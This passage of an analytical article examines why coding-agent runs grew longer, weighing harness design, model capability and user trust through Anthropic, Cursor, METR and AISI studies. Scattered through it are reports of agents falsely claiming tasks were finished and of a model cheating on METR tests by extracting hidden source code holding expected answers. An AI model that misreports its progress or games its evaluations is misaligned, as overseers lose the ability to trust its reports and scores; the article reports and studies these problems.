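| Second build | 1 h 2 min | $36.89 |
| Second check | 7 min | $3.09 |
| Third build | 11 min | $5.88 |
| Third check | 10 min | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 h 50 min | $124.70 |

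The first build is the best evidence that the model had taken over work from the harness, because Opus 4.6 worked coherently for more than two hours without the sprints that Opus 4.5 had needed. The evaluator still found important gaps. After the first build, users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and after the second, the record button turned on and off without recording anything.

The three checks took only 25 minutes, but the builder spent another 73 minutes working on the gaps they found. Without an evaluator, the run would have ended after about 2 hours 12 minutes, with those gaps still there. Checking and repairs made it almost three quarters longer. Anthropic concludes that an evaluator is worth its cost only for work that the current model can't do reliably alone. As models improve, removing the evaluator could therefore shorten runs without making the product worse.

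The request, the model and the harness all changed, so the fall from six hours to under four doesn't measure the benefit of the simpler harness. Anthropic gives no result for Opus 4.6 with sprints on the music program, or for Opus 4.5 without them. The developer reached the conclusion by removing parts of the harness and examining the results, but describes only this run in detail.

The same shift affects how an agent handles tool output. With masking, the harness hides old results according to a fixed rule. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* instead describes letting Claude write code that filters the output before it enters the context window. The harness has to provide a way to run the code, but Claude decides what to keep. Opus 4.6's BrowseComp score rose from 45.3% to 61.6% when it could filter output this way.

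Other parts of a harness help for reasons that have little to do with the model's ability to plan. In a project where parallel agents built a C compiler, Anthropic found that Claude couldn't tell how much time was passing and would spend hours running tests if left alone. The harness therefore included a fast option that ran only 1% or 10% of the tests, which made runs shorter by cutting wasted time.

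Harnesses also have to recover from machine failures. Anthropic's hosted agents originally kept the history, the harness and the workspace in one container. If the container crashed, the whole session was lost, however capable the model was. Anthropic later moved the history to a separate log, so a new harness can now read the log and resume from the last recorded event.

### Cursor's agents that ran for a week

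Cursor extended the running time from hours to days. In November 2025 Wilson Lin, an engineer there, started a side project to see whether agents could build a web browser. He asked Opus 4.5 for a detailed plan and kept telling it to continue. Lin recounts in *Towards self-driving codebases* that the model lost track of the work and often stopped and reported success when it was far from finished.

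Lin then switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, published in January 2026, reports that Opus 4.5 still "tends to stop earlier" and take shortcuts. This qualifies Anthropic's account of the model. Even if Opus 4.5 no longer wrapped up early as its context window filled, it may still have been quicker than GPT-5.2 to call a huge job finished.

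A single agent would also have been too slow, so Lin built a harness for many agents and redesigned it several times:

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equal agents choose tasks through a shared file | Agents blocked each other's access, so that 20 did the work of one to three, and all of them avoided difficult tasks |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers, and a judge that decides whether to continue | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt |
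| One lead agent plans and manages the workers continuously, with no judge | The lead agent paused at random, stopped handing out work and claimed completion too early |
| Planners divide the project among subplanners and workers | Small errors remained, which Lin accepted for the sake of speed |

In the final design, each worker has its own copy of the code and writes a report when it finishes a task. The harness sends the report to the planner as a new message, which restarts the planner even if it had treated its work as done. The agents also summarize their history when they reach the context limit and keep rewriting their notes so that old information doesn't pile up.

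Like Anthropic, Lin removed parts of the harness, including an agent that checked and combined all the workers' code. With hundreds of workers, that agent had become a bottleneck, and the workers could resolve most conflicts themselves. But Lin kept fresh starts, and wrote in January that the system still needed them periodically to counter drift and tunnel vision. Anthropic's decision to drop resets may work better for a build of a few hours than for one that lasts a week.

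The browser agents ran for close to a week and wrote more than a million lines of code. Lin's two accounts don't make clear whether the harness still included the judge then. In an interview Willison published as *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents were working at once at the peak. If that many had worked all week, adding up their overlapping runs, as OpenAI does for Codex, would give 336,000 hours, or about 38 years.

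The week is the elapsed time for the whole system, not the run length of one agent. Individual workers start and stop while the system continues. A screenshot from the interview shows one of these harnesses after nearly 46 hours, with 232 tasks finished and 111 in progress. Users can stop the system once it starts but can't redirect it. Lin thought it could probably run for longer than a week.

Cursor's other long project, moving its own editor's code from one web framework to another, took more than three weeks. The migration added 266,000 lines and removed 193,000, and still needed careful review. It was probably not one uninterrupted run, since Lin said in the interview that the longest run at the time had lasted about a week.

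### What critics found in the browser

Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the browser "kind of works", as Goldman (2026) reports in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build*. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that the published code couldn't be compiled into a working program and produced 34 errors. The programmer, who writes as embedding-shapes, checked the last 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly. Cursor had provided no working version or instructions for reproducing its demonstration.

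Lin says the system tolerated small errors on purpose. When every commit had to be perfect, one typo could halt all the agents while many of them tried to fix it. The harness therefore let workers commit broken code and relied on others to repair it soon afterwards. The critic's check shows that Cursor published the code in a broken state, but not that the browser had never compiled, because 100 commits represent only six minutes of work at the peak rate of about 1,000 an hour. Lin later suggested taking regular snapshots and having an agent repair them before release.

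Cursor soon added instructions, and Willison (2026) was then able to compile the browser, as he reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. It displayed Google's home page and his blog legibly, but with misplaced icons and badly styled buttons. In the later interview it also loaded Wikipedia and CNN, somewhat slowly. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, was switched off because the agents hadn't finished that part. It's unclear whether agents or people had repaired the code.

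The agents also hadn't written everything from scratch. They had used an existing library for arranging items on a page, and an existing JavaScript engine to use until their own was ready. Lin blamed the instructions for not saying what the agents had to write themselves. For a later run, Lin listed the libraries they couldn't use.

embedding-shapes then built a competing browser with a single Codex agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it took three days and 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million lines from Cursor's agents. It could display web pages without any borrowed Rust libraries (Rust is the programming language both projects used). A person guided that agent throughout, and the two browsers don't have the same features, so this isn't a fair race. Still, a result good enough to display a web page clearly didn't require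 a million lines of code or thousands of agents.

*Introducing Long-running Agents* describes a version of Cursor's harness that the company released to some subscribers on 12 February 2026. The agent proposes a plan and waits for the user to approve it, and several agents then check each other's work against the plan. *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* gives three examples from early testers: a chat platform that took 36 hours, a mobile app that took 30, and a rebuilt login and permissions system that took 25.

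Cursor says that users accepted the resulting code about as often as code from other agents, but gives no figures. Including the browser and the framework change, five Cursor projects have a published duration. Anthropic gives exact durations for three runs, including the 20-minute comparison. Both companies chose which runs to describe, and neither reports how many others failed or stopped early.

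## Same model, different harness or budget: tests by METR and the UK AI Security Institute

The long runs that Anthropic and Cursor describe involved different jobs and often different models, so they don't isolate the harness's effect. METR and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, have run more controlled experiments. METR gave two models the same tasks in different harnesses, while AISI gave models the same tasks with increasing token budgets.

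### METR's four harnesses

METR makes most of its time-horizon measurements in two harnesses of its own, ReAct and Triframe. In February 2026 METR compared them with Claude Code and Codex:

| Harness | Model | Token budget | How it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Opus 4.5 | 8 million | The agent acts, sees the result and acts again |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.5 | 8 million | A similar loop, but the main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan |
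| Triframe | GPT-5 | 16 million | Before each action, one subagent gives advice, several propose actions and several more rate them; the harness executes only the top-rated action |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 16 million | A simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files |

Claude Code and Codex also have much more elaborate prompts, with instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Their developers have optimized the products for their own models, whereas METR hasn't optimized its harnesses for any model family. For the test, METR added messages to both products showing the agent how many tokens it had left, and made the products retry when a request to the model timed out.

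METR then looked at tasks on which a product had done much worse than METR's own harness. In some cases the scoring code had rejected a correct answer because it contained extra spaces or line breaks, and METR corrected those scores. METR looked only for errors that had hurt the products, so any bias this step introduced would have favored the products.

### What 50.7% of bootstrap samples means

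A time horizon depends on which tasks are in the test. Researchers estimate how much by using bootstrap samples. A program draws tasks at random from the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, until the sample has as many tasks as the test. Some tasks appear more than once and others not at all. The program calculates both harnesses' time horizons from the sample, records which is longer, and repeats this many times. AISI, for example, draws 1,000 samples for its own time horizons and resamples individual runs as well as tasks.

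Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result favors Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant. By the usual standard, one harness would have to beat the other in more than 97.5% of samples.

The percentages also don't measure how large the differences are. A harness that consistently lengthened the time horizon by 1% would win nearly every sample, while one that lengthened it by 30% on average might win only 70% of them if its results varied a lot between tasks. METR therefore concludes only that Claude Code and Codex don't make a huge difference for these two models. METR hadn't found major improvements in its earlier tests of Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 in Claude Code, or of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in Codex, either.

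### Four times as many tokens

Claude Code might need more tokens than ReAct to do the same work. To check, METR plotted each agent's score at different levels of token use, counting every run still going at that point as a failure. An agent about to run out of tokens may hurry to submit something, which would show up as a sudden rise at the end of the curve.

The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hadn't clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens. METR reran the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

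AISI's researchers equate 16 million tokens with about 250 steps on one set of coding tasks. At that rate, METR raised the budget from about 125 steps to 500, or from 42 minutes to 2 hours 47 minutes at 20 seconds a step. METR doesn't report how much of the extra budget the agents used. The time horizon would stay the same if they stopped by themselves before using 8 million tokens, in which case the runs were no longer than before, or if they worked for much longer and still failed.

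### Does METR's harness understate what the products can do?

Critics have argued that METR's results understate what programmers can do with Claude Code and Codex, because so much work has gone into making those harnesses good at software engineering. Some credit the two products, rather than better models, with much of the practical progress in coding agents in 2025.

METR's main reply is that its test found no clear advantage for either product. METR adds that this isn't very surprising, because people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and check the work as it goes, whereas the agent in METR's tests gets no human input. GPT-5 in Codex often acted as if a user were present, ending many runs with a short report that offered to do more, such as committing the changes.

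This is a good explanation for the result, but it also limits what we can conclude from the result about everyday use. For example, the updates that reduced Claude Code's approval prompts make no difference in a test where nobody has to approve anything. METR's comparison therefore doesn't contradict the idea that harness changes lengthened Claude Code's longest turns.

METR also acknowledged that its versions of the two products were still "rough around the edges", and it thinks prompts encouraging the agent not to give up early could help moderately. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes stuck too closely to its plan. In one run, it found only in the last part of a four-part plan that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway. On another task, which limited the number of times it could query a function, it wasted most of the queries in several runs on a script that didn't print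 the results.

GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might also have done better there than ordinary GPT-5. METR doubts that it would have more than doubled the time horizon. But according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, METR's time horizons at 80% reliability have doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, so an increase just short of doubling would equal about four months of progress.

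The result also depends on which METR harness each product is compared with. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and the reverse was true for GPT-5. METR therefore compared each product with the better of its two harnesses for that model. METR doesn't always use its own harnesses. Before a full measurement, it tries out the model on a small set of tasks to choose a suitable harness, and the candidates include Claude Code and Codex.

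With newer models, the harness may also affect the score by changing how often the model cheats. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in ReAct, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the runs with cheating. METR believes that a harness's prompts can influence the cheating rate, so a model could score differently in two harnesses even if it were equally capable in both.

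METR's comparison covers only models from 2025, and repeating it with the latest ones would be difficult. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### Similar success, different amounts of work

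METR measured which tasks the agents completed, not how long they ran. A harness could double an agent's run length without changing its time horizon if the agent spent the extra time on repeated checks, waiting or attempts that still failed.

Other researchers have found large differences in cost between harnesses with similar success rates. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Shandong University study that ran five models in three harnesses on nearly 500 software tasks. Claude Code, the most elaborate harness, and mini-SWE-agent, the simplest at about 100 lines of code, had success rates that were statistically equivalent to within five percentage points. This is a stronger finding than METR's failure to detect a difference. The third harness, OpenCode, did worse. With the same model, the cost per task varied up to threefold between harnesses.

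On the study's 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed whether the agent solved the task for 13% of tasks at the median, the same share as when the same model was run again in the same harness.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) found an even larger difference in the amount of work. Two models each attempted 50 command-line tasks in three open-source harnesses. For the same model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between harnesses, but tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

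The harness also influenced how runs failed. With both models, agents in OpenHands-SDK tended to fail when checking their work or to reach the step cap, while agents in OpenCode tended to loop without doing anything until time ran out. The harness can therefore affect which limit a failed run hits, even when the tasks and the model stay the same.

Neither study gives run lengths in minutes, but Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* does. Runta tested the model Kimi K3 in 12 harness setups, with 30 trials in each. Kimi K3 solved 20 tasks in Codex and 19 in Claude Code. The median successful run took 6 minutes 43 seconds in Codex and 9 minutes 38 seconds in Claude Code, or 43% longer. The median cost per task was more than five times as high in Claude Code. Runta ran the test on its own commercial platform, and the tasks are far too short to be good evidence about runs of several hours. Still, the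 results show how a harness can lengthen runs without helping the agent solve more tasks.

### AISI raises the budget on cyber tasks

AISI's tests of cybersecurity skills gave a very different result from METR's budget check. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes experiments by AISI and the security company Irregular. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 steps. Both used compaction or something similar so that a full context window wouldn't end a run before it reached that limit.

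Agents solved an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so going from 25 million to 50 million tokens helped only about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million.

At some point, extra tokens mostly prolong runs that can't succeed. AISI and Irregular measured this by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. On difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell as the budget grew, because more agents had time to finish. It later rose because the remaining agents had made a fatal mistake or faced a problem they couldn't solve.

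AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures the effect in time horizons. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the longest task in the set takes a person 12 hours. For another recent model, the time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which is well within the range of the tasks.

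The budget also affects how fast models seem to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, because newer models gained more from a larger budget. The time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench likewise held back the newest Claude models most.

AISI suggests that a small budget hurts performance most on long tasks because they need more tokens. It estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

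AISI still uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens for its long-term comparisons, partly because the best models do so well without it that their time horizons can't be calculated. In the May results, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks under this cap, and it always solved the sixth when AISI removed the cap. Claude Mythos Preview always solved all six under the cap.

If the budget is set in dollars, the model's price matters just as much. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* puts the cost of a 100-million-token AISI test at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. At those prices, $5 buys about 6 million tokens with Opus and 420 million with DeepSeek.

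### When more tokens help

In March, AISI acknowledged that METR's results suggested larger budgets might not help with all software tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) then tested six models on software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, using one simple harness with compaction. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the highest level typically used in published tests. The last column divides that gain by the number of times the budget was doubled.

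| Test | Budget in tokens | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
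| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | Less than 0.1 |

Terminal-Bench scores rose only a little, but the budget also rose by only about a third. The gain per doubling of the budget is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. Results on the two software tests differ more from each other than Terminal-Bench results do from those in mathematics, so the difference between software and cybersecurity doesn't fully explain the contrast between METR's and AISI's results.

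The starting budget explains part of the contrast. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. METR started at 8 million, so its results may already have included most of that gain.

Many agents also stop before they use up their token budget. In one version of the experiment, agents could submit up to 999 answers without learning whether any were correct. After each answer, the harness prompted them to refine it or try something else. On SWE-Bench Pro, 92% of these runs ended because the agent kept submitting essentially the same answer, and 8% used up the budget. On Terminal-Bench, about a third used it up.

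Letting agents continue after their first answer raised SWE-Bench Pro scores much more than the extra tokens did. When a task counted as solved if any answer was correct, the success rate rose by 14.4 points between the first answer and the best result, mostly within four answers. It rose by 12.7 points even when the harness didn't tell agents whether they were right. The main limit on many of these runs had been the agent's decision that it was finished.

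This may also help explain METR's result. If Opus 4.5 submitted a wrong answer after using 5 million tokens, it made no difference whether it had 3 million or 27 million left. A prompt to check its work and try again, similar to goal mode in Codex, might have helped more. Cyber tasks are different because the agent usually finds out whether it has succeeded, so it has a reason to continue after a failed attempt.

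A larger budget therefore raises the success rate only if the old budget was ending runs in which the agent could still make progress. This was true of GPT-5.5 on the sixth long cyber task. The older Sonnet 4.5 stopped improving on The Last Ones well before it reached its 100-million-token limit, apparently because the rest of the task was too hard for it. Raising the limit further would probably have lengthened its run without much more progress.

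McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that split the same total number of tokens. When a task counted as solved if any of the ten runs succeeded, splitting the budget raised the average score from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench and from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro. In practice, someone would still have to identify the correct result. The advantage of splitting generally shrank with newer models, and on FrontierMath the three newest models did better with a single long run. Better models can therefore make long runs more worthwhile even without a change in the harness.

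### Newer models finish sooner

A better model can also shorten runs. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on its hardest simulated network so far, with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the number of completed runs as 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

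GPT-6 Astra's median solution took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With a 24-hour timeout, at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs would have failed, and the model's slowness would have looked like a lack of ability.

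## Dividing the growth among harness, model and user

GPT-6.2 Astra finished its runs sooner than its predecessor, while many harness changes have made runs longer. When both kinds of change happen in the same months, the net growth in run length doesn't show how much each contributed. Separating their effects requires testing combinations that users rarely see, such as an old model in a new harness.

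### Four measurements instead of two

In an invented example, the longest turns last 25 minutes with the old harness and old model, and 45 minutes when both are new. Someone also tests the two mixed combinations:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness | 25 min | 30 min |
| New harness | 32 min | 45 min |

Counting the harness first gives it 7 of the 20 extra minutes (32 − 25) and leaves 13 for the model. Counting the model first gives the model 5 minutes (30 − 25) and the harness 15. Since neither order is more correct, one solution is to average them:

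harness = (7 + 15) / 2 = 11 minutes

model = (5 + 13) / 2 = 9 minutes

These averages always add up to the total. They are called Shapley values, after Lloyd Shapley, who introduced the method in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

The new harness alone adds 7 minutes and the new model alone adds 5, but together they add 20. The other 8 minutes are the interaction, which appears only when both are new (45 − 32 − 30 + 25 = 8). The Shapley value gives half of the interaction to each, but that equal split is a convention and doesn't show which mattered more. Reporting the 7, 5 and 8 minutes separately is more informative. An interaction can also be negative, as with Anthropic's context resets, which a newer model apparently made unnecessary.

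The size of the interaction depends on whether the effects are expected to add or multiply. The new harness alone lengthens turns by 28% and the new model alone by 20%. If the effects multiply, the two together should give 38.4 minutes, compared with 37 if they add, and the interaction shrinks from 8 minutes to 6.6.

For Claude Code, Anthropic has published only the equivalent of the 25 and the 45, not the mixed combinations, so its figures fit any split of the growth.

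### Users as a third factor

The example assumes that users behave the same throughout. Suppose instead that they come to trust the agent, switch off its approval prompts and give it bigger jobs. That doubles the number of combinations to eight:

| | Cautious users | Trusting users |
|---|---|---|
| Old harness, old model | 25 min | 28 min |
| New harness only | 32 min | 37 min |
| New model only | 30 min | 35 min |
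| New harness, new model | 45 min | 61 min |

The total growth is now 36 minutes, and the three changes can be counted in six orders. On average across these orders, the harness accounts for 15 minutes, the model for 13 and the users for 8. Users' trust adds only 3 minutes if it is counted first, because the old agent soon stops for other reasons, but 16 if it is counted last. Including users lowers the harness's share of the growth from 55% to 42%.

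Trust is harder to handle than the other two factors because it partly depends on them. If a new model makes fewer mistakes, people may leave it alone for longer. The calculation attributes that extra time to the users, although it wouldn't exist without the new model. Someone who wants to know what would have happened without the model should count it as the model's effect. Someone deciding whether to train employees to delegate more may prefer to count it separately. Researchers have to choose which of these questions they are answering before they can divide the growth.

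### A real two-by-two

Researchers can fill in all four cells more easily with benchmarks, which have no users. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness with parts they could switch on and off. They ran four open models in it on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, capped at 300 steps. Three of the models were different sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron 3, so size can stand in for capability.

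One of the parts was planning, in which the model writes a plan and keeps it up to date. The median run lengths on SWE-bench Verified for the smallest and largest Nemotron were:

| | Nemotron 30B | Nemotron 550B |
|---|---|---|
| Without planning | 5 steps | 108 steps |
| With planning | 40 steps | 74 steps |

Planning lengthened the small model's runs by 35 steps and shortened the large model's by 34. The Shapley value averages these opposite effects, so it credits planning with only half a step of the 69-step increase from the top left cell to the bottom right, even though planning greatly changes run length for both models.

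The small model tended to stop early. Without planning, 69% of its runs ended before it had edited anything. With planning, that share fell to 28% and the success rate rose from 13.6% to 25.2%. The large model tended to keep checking repairs it had already made. Planning cut much of this checking, and the model's success rate changed only slightly, from 67.8% to 65.8%.

Fan and colleagues also varied the size of the context window. With 32,000 tokens and nothing to shorten the history, median runs on SWE-bench Verified lasted 20 to 30 steps. With masking, summaries or both, they lasted about 50 to 180. At 128,000 tokens, most of the difference disappeared because only 9% of unmanaged runs overflowed the window, down from 79% at 32,000. A test with a small window would therefore greatly overstate how much compaction lengthens runs for a model with a large one.

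### Why studies of scores disagree

Most benchmark studies divide up differences in scores rather than in run lengths. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open models in five harnesses, including Codex and Claude Code. Each model-harness pair attempted 107 medical tasks three times, for 8,025 runs in total. The model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, and the interaction between them for another 12%. The remaining 18% was variation between repeated runs.

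Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, found nearly the opposite. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and changing the harness produced 7.8 times as much variance as changing the model. Applying Wang and colleagues' formula to the average scores from these tests gives the harness 88%, the model 3% and the interaction between them 9%, leaving out variation between repeated runs.

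The studies probably disagree mainly because they compared different things. Zhang and colleagues chose three models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and deliberately varied the harnesses, from a minimal one to one that checks each step and can return to an earlier state. Wang and colleagues used already released harnesses with a more varied group of models. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, tested an even wider range of models, from GPT-5-nano to Opus 4.6, each in two harnesses. Across 54 benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harness.

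None of these percentages applies to the growth in run length. To explain that growth in Claude Code, researchers would have to compare the harness versions and models that people used in September 2025 and January 2026.

Dividing the growth among harness, model and user would also require measuring duration directly, because agents with similar scores can take very different numbers of steps. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test on unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 with a median of 160 steps, and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7 with a median of 33.

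### What a cap hides

If a timeout stops a run after 60 minutes, the log shows only that the run would have lasted longer than that. Statisticians call such an observation censored. Counting the run as 60 minutes makes the average too low, and leaving it out makes the average even lower.

*Harness or Model?* (2026) shows how a time limit can distort a comparison. The experiment stopped every run after 20 minutes. In one neutral harness, 32 of 160 runs reached that limit, compared with one run in the model's native harness. The median completed run took 596 seconds in the neutral harness and 392 seconds in the native one. The real gap was larger, because the neutral harness's median leaves out the slowest fifth of its runs.

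A median can still be calculated when a cap cuts off fewer than half of the runs. A cap distorts the highest percentiles much more easily, and these show most of the reported growth. In *Agents' Last Exam*, 3.8% of runs reached a five-hour cap. The 99th percentile is therefore five hours, and it would still be five hours even if a new model could work for a week. If the test's designers raised the cap to ten hours, the percentile could double even if the agents had already been able to work that long months earlier.

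A time limit can make agents look less capable than they are. In a small experiment, *SpecPath* (2026) took 41 coding runs that had been cut off after 20 minutes and repeated them with a 40-minute limit. All 41 finished, and 26 of the 32 with valid scores succeeded. *SpecPath* warns against generalizing from this because the sample contains only runs that had timed out. The agents also started over, so a few might have finished within 20 minutes on the second attempt.

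Raising a time limit reveals much less when agents stop by themselves. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), in which agents keep building on their own code, found that few failures came from running out of time. In 52% of failed stages, the agent reported that the work was complete and mentioned no problem. The limit didn't cut these runs short, but they can't show what a larger time budget would do because the agents seldom used all the time they had.

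### Estimating each cause of stopping separately

Medical researchers analyze data like this with a method called competing-risks analysis. They follow each patient until the first of several possible events, such as death from cancer or from heart disease. As *Competing risks and the clinical community* explains, the data consist of the time to the first event and its cause. An agent's run has the same structure, since it lasts until the first of several possible endings.

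The basic quantity is the cause-specific hazard, which is the rate at which one cause ends the runs that are still going:

hazard of cause *j* in a period = runs that cause *j* ended in that period / runs still going at its start

A censored run, such as one that a timeout cut off after 60 minutes, counts among the runs still going until the cutoff and then drops out of the calculation.

Suppose that in every ten minutes, 30% of the runs still going finish the task, 10% stop with a question and 10% stop at a permission prompt. Half continue through each ten minutes, so 0.2% are still going after 90 minutes. If the developers remove the prompts and the other rates stay the same, 60% continue through each ten minutes and 1.0% are still going after 90. Removing the prompts makes runs of more than 90 minutes about five times as common, even though prompts ended only one run in five.

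That prediction assumes that the runs stopped by prompts would otherwise have continued like the rest, but prompts may come up mostly in difficult jobs, where the agent would soon have asked a question anyway. Logs can't show whether this is so, because they record only what stopped each run first.

A change to one way of ending a run can also affect how often runs end in other ways. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with an obstacle they couldn't remove, and about a third of the runs reached the 80-step cap. Far fewer runs reached the same cap when the agents also had a tool for passing the problem to someone else.

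The method works only if the harness records why each run ended. Wang and colleagues recorded these reasons and found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 clinical calculation runs in the ZeroClaw harness. In Codex and Claude Code, the same model usually produced a scorable answer. With only a table of scores, these timeouts would have looked like wrong answers.

Many evaluations don't make this distinction. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) examined 102 safety evaluations of agents and found that 79 counted running out of budget as a failure. None published everything needed for a full competing-risks analysis. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simpler version with only one kind of ending, and treats agents that reach the last of 20 steps without that ending as censored.

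### The comparisons that exist

The table lists the most useful comparisons and how well each one isolates the factor that varied.

| What varied | What stayed the same | Case | How clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Model | Xia and colleagues' compaction thresholds for search agents | Very clean, since only one setting changed |
| Harness | Model | Lindenbauer and colleagues' test of masking and summaries | Clean, but a step cap may hide growth in the longest runs |
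| Harness | Model | METR's test of Claude Code and Codex | Less clean, because whole products differ in many ways; no run lengths |
| Model | Harness | Fan and colleagues' three sizes of Nemotron | Clean, but compares small and large models, not old and new ones |
| Model | Harness, roughly | Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in Jellyfish's data | Weak, because users chose the model and Claude Code kept changing |
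| Time and memory limits, and model | Tasks | Gupta and colleagues' Claude models with and without limits | Clean, but measures scores |
| Users | Harness and model, roughly | Johnston and colleagues' OpenAI employees and customers | Weak, because their jobs and allowances differ; daily totals only |
| Users | Harness, roughly; model family by statistical adjustment | Anthropic's novices and experts | Better, because it also adjusts for the type of work, but people still choose their own tasks |

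The clean comparisons all use benchmark tasks with no user present, so they can't measure the effect of approval prompts or trust. The effects in different rows also can't be added together, because they come from different models, tasks and starting limits.

### Data that would identify the shares

As with goal mode, the most direct test of a limit is to change it for randomly chosen accounts. A company could raise a timeout for half of its users, wait a few weeks and compare all turns in both groups, including those that ended long before the old timeout. New models, holidays and new customers would affect both groups alike.

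Such a test needs a lot of data because the longest turns are rare. Suppose one turn in 1,000 lasts more than 45 minutes, and the new timeout raises that to 1.2 in 1,000. Each group would need about 430,000 turns for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more in practice because turns by the same person resemble each other. Large developers have enough turns to do this. Anthropic sampled 500,000 completed turns just to classify why Claude stops.

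If the test lasted only a few days, it would mostly measure the effect of the timeout. Over a month or two, users might notice that the agent could handle longer jobs and start assigning them, so the result would also include some of the effect of their growing trust.

A company with a new model and a harness update ready at the same time could divide its accounts into four groups and give them the model, the update, both, or neither. This would fill in the two-by-two table with real turns, including the interaction between model and harness. Some customers would have to wait a few weeks for the new model, which may be why companies don't do this.

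Researchers outside the companies could run old models in new harnesses, and new models in old ones, as long as both remain available. For Claude Code, they could run Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on the same set of jobs in both the September 2025 and January 2026 versions. Zhang and colleagues recommend such a grid as the minimum for a valid comparison, but with the same stopping rules in every cell. Using the same rules makes sense for comparing scores, but a study of run length has to let them differ, because caps and timeouts are part of what changed.

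Very long limits would censor few runs in these tests, and the researchers could work out from the same records which runs any shorter cap would have cut off. The agents shouldn't be able to see the limit, or they might pace themselves. A fixed set of jobs also leaves out any growth that comes from users asking for more.

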